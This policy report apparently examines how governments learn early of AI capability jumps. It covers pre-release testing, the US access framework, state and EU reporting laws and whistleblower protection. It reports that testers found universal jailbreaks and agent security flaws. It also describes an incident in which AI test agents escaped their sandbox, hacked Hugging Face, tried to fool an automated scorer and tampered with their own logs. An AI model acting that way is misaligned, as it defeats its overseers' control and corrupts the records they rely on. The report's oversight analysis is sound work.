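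Tighter controls also make a test more likely to miss an ability, because an agent that can't reach the internet may do worse than a real attacker's agent would. Testers could reduce this problem by building copies of the websites and tools that an attacker would use, though a capable model might detect the copies.

### What developers get from it

The most tangible benefit for companies is that government testers find flaws in their products for free. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI's reports had also led OpenAI to strengthen its protections against biological misuse.

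The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. But its testers now need several hours, up from minutes, to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as progress made with the companies. The companies' safeguards teams presumably deserve much of the credit.

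Government testers can draw on secret intelligence and on specialists in chemical and biological weapons whom a company would struggle to recruit. They may be the only people who can tell a developer whether its model would really help a weapons programme.

The third benefit is credibility. Customers and politicians discount what a company says about its own model, whether it calls the model safe or alarmingly powerful. Anthropic gained when AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up, while others were accusing the company of hype. Companies might therefore be most eager to submit a model when they expect a flattering result.

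These benefits give developers a reason to take part in testing but little reason to start early, because a company can have its safeguards tested, its flaws fixed and its claims confirmed in the last two weeks before a release. A government that wants more warning has to specify in the agreement when testing starts, for instance by requiring that testers get access when the developer first uses a model internally.

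## Who controls early access to models

Governments also decide who can see a model and when, so a developer that is willing to share one early may still not do so. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets the general terms, and an unpublished framework from August 2026 specifies the details. Between June and September, the White House asked companies to restrict access to new models, and one of these requests put British testers' early access in doubt.

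### What the executive order offers

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting CISA and White House officials. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role. Because the tests measure only hacking, a model could become much better at biology or AI research without qualifying.

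The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. The government must protect the developer's secrets. Under a separate clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

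These terms give developers a lot of discretion. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period also counts back from a planned release date, which a model kept for a company's own staff doesn't have.

The question about models under development may be the most useful part for early warning. A company has to say something about what its model can do to ask it, and has a reason to ask early because the answer affects its launch plans. Officials could then start preparing weeks before they get the model.

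The order also tries to get warnings to people who can use them. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It may struggle, because the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the Treasury didn't specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

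### From 90 days to 30

Under a draft of the order that Gizmodo obtained in May, companies would have volunteered access up to 90 days before wider release. Some companies wanted about 14 days, according to CNN reporting relayed in *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the signing. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had told the president that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases. Sacks also feared that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

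The table shows how useful different periods of early access would be in the earlier example of a model that staff use for 60 days before release. It assumes testing takes two weeks and that everyone outside the company except the testers gets the model on the same day.

| When testers get the model | Stage the model has reached | Warning left after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before release | Still in training | 76 days |
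| 60 days before | Staff are starting to use it | 46 days |
| 30 days before | Staff have used it for a month | 16 days |
| 14 days before | Staff have used it for over six weeks | None |
| 7 days before | Release is a week away | None, and the results come a week late |

If defenders need six weeks to prepare, only the first two rows give them enough time. The drawback of the 90-day window is that a model still in training may not yet have the skill testers are looking for.

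A staged release can recover some of the lost time. The order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so if partners get a model a month before the public, the government could have it two months before.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and went through it with invited companies on 4 August. The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings.

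Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed (the public can't download its files), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. According to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, the White House didn't let companies scan or photograph the document, and they have been relying largely on memory. One source said the definition basically assumes that companies know when they are making a new frontier model. A reluctant company can therefore say it didn't think its model qualified, and officials can't easily tell whether that is true.

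Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. There is a good argument for this. A later version may perform much better, as AISI found with Mythos Preview, and testers would then have to repeat their work. But the request pushes companies towards the bottom rows of the table. If a company submitted its model ten days before launch, the results of a two-week test would arrive four days after launch.

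A model can also do harm before its launch. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Its researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents in a test involving an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, Nolan reports. A review that starts shortly before launch could easily miss an event like this.

During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them in detail. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but didn't specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. If so, the rule would partly address the risks of internal deployment, but it would also give a company a strong reason to offer the government a week of access rather than go a month without using its best model. But the limit might apply only to government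 employees, which would fit the order's requirement to guard against insiders.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer theirs anyway. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, and review before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterwards.

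### The access dispute

While agencies were still writing the framework, the White House was deciding case by case who could see what. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. CAISI and AISI did publish a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July.

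A ban on publishing needn't weaken a private early signal, because CAISI could still brief other agencies. But state governments, hospitals and foreign partners outside those briefings would learn less. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether the government had acted on what it knew.

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed on 12 June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and the White House had previewed its capabilities. Gold's *White House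 asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that this wasn't the company's preferred long-term approach. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model was released to the public on 9 July.

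This seems to be a private early signal that worked, because officials learned of a powerful model before the public did and acted before its release. They may have had about four weeks' notice, if OpenAI showed them the model's abilities when their talks began. Much of the story comes from anonymous sources, so the exact timing is uncertain.

The two June cases also gave other developers a reason to talk to officials early. OpenAI, which had talked to them early, had to wait about two weeks for a wide release, while Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released. But developers could also see that if they showed officials a strong model, they might be asked to hold it back. Sacks warned that limiting access to the best American models endangered Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

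The next dispute involved Britain's AISI, which hadn't tested Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September for approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model even though similar American organisations had access. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had neither explained the decision nor linked it to AISI's July findings about Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). In its launch announcement, the company wrote that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad.

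On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. However, AISI had early access to Mythos Preview in April.

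The American argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown software flaws endangers anyone who hasn't patched them, and each new group of users makes a leak more likely. But testers usually run a model on the developer's computers, which reduces that risk, and many of the flaws will be in software that both countries use. The delay could also deprive American officials of useful results, because AISI is better funded and can compare new models with older ones.

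The request threatened to remove any lead time for Britain. Kelly notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. If AISI had to wait for American tests to finish, it might not start its own until British users already had the models.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him explaining that a country that relies on someone else's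 technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though this alone doesn't show that it got the model before release.

Agreements with companies can't fully protect Britain from another such request. Britain would also need a commitment from Washington, ideally with a maximum delay, such as 14 days after American testers receive a model. Companies could promise to send AISI a brief notice with the model's name and main test scores even when they can't share the model. Britain would then get a warning during a dispute over access, unless Washington objected to the notice too.

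### Secrecy, licensing and civilian control

Officials have a good case for keeping some of this secret. If the government published its hacking tests, developers' models could learn the questions, and hostile states could see which attacks worried American defenders most. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker, because it mainly covers procedure and the order requires only the tests to be classified. When the White House announced it had finished the framework, an official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

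Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and argued that such a rulebook doesn't work if only companies can read it. The government could publish the deadlines, the definition of a covered model and each agency's duties, and still keep warnings private by classifying the tests and results. Congress could then check whether companies and officials had done what they agreed to.

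Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". According to the legal analysis site Lawfare, the order's drafters had expected this objection and wrote the clause against mandatory licensing to answer it.

Events over the summer give Thierer's charge some support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners they chose for early access to their cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. However, the order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and OpenAI's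 wait was short.

This informal pressure probably both helps and harms early warning. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That gives them a reason to take part, much as drug companies go to the FDA because they need its approval. But drug companies can read the FDA's rules and find out beforehand what evidence it will want. An AI developer that can't tell what would satisfy officials may show them less, or show it later.

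Policymakers also disagree about which part of government should receive the models. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight of frontier AI belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", in a civilian agency outside the national security apparatus. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thinks it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access, though he wants the Commerce Department involved too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said the agency wants access to "all the models".

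The NSA has skilled hackers and secret intelligence, so it is well placed to judge a dangerous model. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so a developer may doubt that it will disclose every flaw a model finds. A civilian agency could also test models' abilities in biology and AI research, and Congress could question it more openly. The two could share the work if one of them clearly had the job of warning hospitals and state governments. The Congressional Research Service points out that keeping sensitive details from several developers in one place would attract hackers, so whoever receives the models will need good security.

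People in the industry told Semafor that smaller developers that weren't invited to the August briefing may not volunteer for review because they don't know enough about it. Some companies that work with open models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", although others could benefit from facing fewer obstacles as they catch up. The main danger for a regulator is that the next capability jump could come from a company that wasn't at the briefing.

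The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed using independent assessors. A diplomatic dispute might be less likely to interrupt tests by assessors who worked for neither the developer nor the government. The assessors would still need the developer's permission unless a law required access.

For now, most new commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as an invitation to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Audits and board papers could contain early evidence of a capability jump, but this would help a regulator only if someone were required to pass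 it on.

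## Reports on unreleased models that the law requires

A large developer that doesn't volunteer its models for government review still has to obey any reporting laws that cover it. California and the European Union already have such laws in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government had its own reporting rule until January 2025.

### What developers must tell California

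The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in revenue the year before count as large frontier developers and have more duties. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the law's only routine report on models that nobody outside the company has used.

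The duty leaves developers discretion over when and what they report. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and a summary has to cover only the assessments the developer has made. Developers write their own safety frameworks, but they can't simply stop making assessments, because the published framework must describe how they assess internal risks and the state can fine them for not following it.

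"Catastrophic risk" is also a narrow term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The list doesn't include faster AI research, so a developer whose new model had doubled the pace of its research might have nothing to report unless it concluded that the model had also become harder to control.

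All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Giving the model to outside partners for their own use counts as deployment, so the report can come out before general release. The report is public and comes after internal use has begun, so it isn't a private early signal.

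The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban seems to cover the confidential summaries too, since it isn't limited to public statements. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only from a large developer. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but wouldn't face that fine.

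*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, describes how legislators weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that mattered the following summer.

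### What California can do with the reports

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers submit both kinds of report. Both are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use. A developer therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will read its summary.

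The same secrecy may stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. The law lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could break into hospital computers, Cal OES staff might reasonably doubt whether they could send it to CISA. A one-sentence amendment could fix this.

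On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Because companies know the most about the technology, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The guide identifies several open questions, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports.

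Verification is the weak part of this arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this, because it gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company or demand its test logs. Carnegie also thinks California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

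From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it will be hard to make the report useful without revealing who was involved.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

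*New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed successor to the RAISE Act. It would give regulators more authority to scrutinise models during development, require audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing power companies use. Access during development would matter most for early warning.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. A yearly audit will usually come too late to warn anyone about a new model. It is mainly useful because the auditor could find out whether a company's earlier reports were honest.

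### Notice before training ends, in Europe

The EU's AI Act can produce a much earlier signal. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Companies allocate chips in advance, so they usually know before training begins whether a model will use that many.

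Officials can learn from the notice that another large model is coming, but not whether it will be unusually capable, because any serious attempt at a frontier model will pass both the European and California thresholds. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. It would pass the European threshold in about three days and California's in about 29.

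The Act also regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it is doubtful that a developer has to notify the Commission about a model it trains in the United States and keeps for its own staff.

The Commission gets more detail later from companies that sign the safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. They promise a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it, though they can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. They also agree to report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that their model was involved: two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents "without undue delay".

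These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This gives it more power to act on a warning than the state laws give any American recipient.

### The American rule that lapsed

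For about a year, the US government also required reports on large training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to train one, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. In January 2024, the White House said it had begun compelling these reports.

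In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Each company would have had to disclose any qualifying training run it planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Officials could have learned of a model before its training started and then asked for its test results.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised its proposal. Since then, developers have had no general federal duty to report a training run. Executive Order 14409 lets them ask whether an unreleased model is covered but doesn't require them to.

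The table compares the old rule with the laws that replaced or outlasted it. It leaves out Illinois, whose main addition is the audit.

| Law | Recipient | Earliest routine report | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, usually quarterly | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million per violation |
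| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission | Notice within two weeks of knowing a model will pass 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
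| Former US rule, as proposed in 2024 | Commerce Department | Quarterly notice of training runs planned for the next six months | None | $10,000 or a year in prison |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's fine for a single violation.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skill with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the prototype was for internal use only and never intended for release.

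METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they found about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

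The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Forlini.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the message board, and staff on call let the test continue |
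| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | OpenAI's internal monitoring raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

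OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. It later acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It isn't clear when, so some officials may have had a private signal before the public announcement. But on 3 August, 13 days after that announcement, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)).

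### Why SB 53 reportedly didn't apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach didn't meet the law's threshold for a report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require harm that no one has reported in this case. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control each count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage.

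The fourth kind, which is less clear-cut, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this category has an exclusion for tests, and it applies only to those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety test. METR and Redwood also found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions.

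Someone could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. The company could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its monitoring, and that nobody had shown a higher risk of catastrophe. The state's narrow reading is plausible, but a law meant to alert officials to dangerous models should be clearer about cases like this one.

Even a clear duty to report might not have helped, because the deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. The next table shows when each set of rules would have required a report if the events had counted as a reportable incident. These deadlines are hypothetical because New York's law wasn't yet in force and the European code may not have applied to an internal test.

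| Deadline | If discovery was the alert of 27 June | If discovery was 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of the dates in the last column. Officials could have been warned before the main attack only if the law had required a report of the June alert, and even then California's 15-day deadline would have been too long. A regulator that wants early warning should therefore require reports of near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment, even when no one has been hurt.

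The breach was also information about a capability jump, because it showed that an unreleased model could get into a real company's systems. OpenAI said it was publishing its early findings partly to help people judge what models could now do. A law that requires a report only when a company releases a model would never have required one on this prototype. California's quarterly summaries could have covered the prototype, but whether OpenAI's did is confidential.

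### OpenAI's request, and California's lawsuit

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind because of the hack. By then it also had less to lose from a stricter law, since its own failure was already public and new duties would bind its rivals too.

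Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, two of those rivals, Anthropic and Meta, said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI's disclosure may have made silence look suspicious, as the theory of unravelling predicts, or it may have prompted the other companies to search their logs. Either way, officials learned of these incidents after a scandal rather than through routine reporting.

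California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, creating a public nuisance, and that it misled the public about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the conduct, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The claims rest on nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53.

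According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, and that the company has warned dozens of other organisations that agents had entered their systems. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

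The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It claims that the subpoenas had produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is right, even a formal legal demand produced little detail within six or seven weeks, about as long as staff may use a model before its release. But if the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, as the state says, the state did learn something important from the investigation that it apparently hadn't learned from routine reports.

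OpenAI published a 37-page report and gave outside researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts, and the state sued it anyway. Lawyers for other developers might now advise them to investigate and publish less. However, the state's complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so a company that kept quiet could be sued too.

### Are thin reports worth requiring?

Critics of mandatory reporting expect lawyers to make companies' summaries accurate but uninformative. SB 53 makes this easy because it punishes false statements but sets no minimum level of detail. A company could write, "We continue to assess the risks of internal use under our framework," which would be true of almost any developer at almost any time. Heavier penalties for false statements give cautious companies more reason to write this vaguely.

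Defenders can reply that a legal duty discourages lying, because a misleading written summary can bring a fine and leaves a dated record for investigators. This makes required reports more credible than statements that carry no penalty, but only modestly so in California, where the fine is small and officials have few ways to discover a lie. The argument is stronger in Europe, because the Commission can impose much larger fines and test the model itself.

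The better argument for a legal duty is that it covers companies that wouldn't volunteer. The White House framework excludes open-weight models and depends on companies coming forward. SB 53 applies to any developer above its thresholds, including those that release open-weight models, so a company that has never dealt with the federal testing centre still has to send Cal OES a summary. Officials can learn from even a thin summary that a company has a model worth asking about.

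Regulators can get more information from these reporting duties if they replace open-ended summaries with questions that have short factual answers, such as the test scores and dates of first internal use suggested earlier. Lawyers can't easily make a number vague, and it is easier to prove that a number is false than that a paragraph is misleading. The law would also have to require companies to run the tests, or they could leave the scores blank.

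Reports of near misses would probably add little to officials' workload. OpenAI is alleged to have had 80 near misses over an unstated period. If each of five developers had that many a year, the state would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. A small team could read them all and follow up on the few that suggested a new ability.

Someone also has to be able to find out what companies don't report. The alert of 27 June was in OpenAI's records for two months before the public heard of it. An auditor with access to those records could have found it, and an employee willing to call the state could have reported it.

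## Checking a company's account through employees and outside evaluators

Employees and outside evaluators can tell a regulator what a company's report leaves out, but employees risk losing their jobs by doing so, and evaluators risk losing access to the company.

### Which employees California protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from using a contract to prevent those reports. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for hacking skill would probably qualify, but an engineer who notices the same skill while using the model to write code probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor.

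The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, the office that receives the companies' own reports. However, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES.

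Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. But a capability jump isn't illegal, so an engineer who knows only that the new model is much better at hacking has little protection for reporting it. The California Legislature could fix this by extending whistleblower protection to everyone who works with an unreleased model.

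An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and only has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, from which nothing goes to the state. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates and brief their directors every quarter.

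A covered employee's report can be shared more widely than the company's own summary of internal risks, because the law clearly lets the attorney general and Cal OES pass such reports to the federal government, including CISA.

### Federal and European protection

Federal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets someone reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond to a serious danger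 from AI.

Contracts have made it harder for employees to speak out. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had allowed it to cancel former employees' shares if they criticised the company.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and they can report directly to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But the directive protects only people who report breaches, and an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer.

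### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

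In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme that let pilots report errors without being disciplined. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA also wrote the rules, investigated violations and could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead, because NASA understood aviation but couldn't punish anyone. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it but doesn't learn who files the reports.

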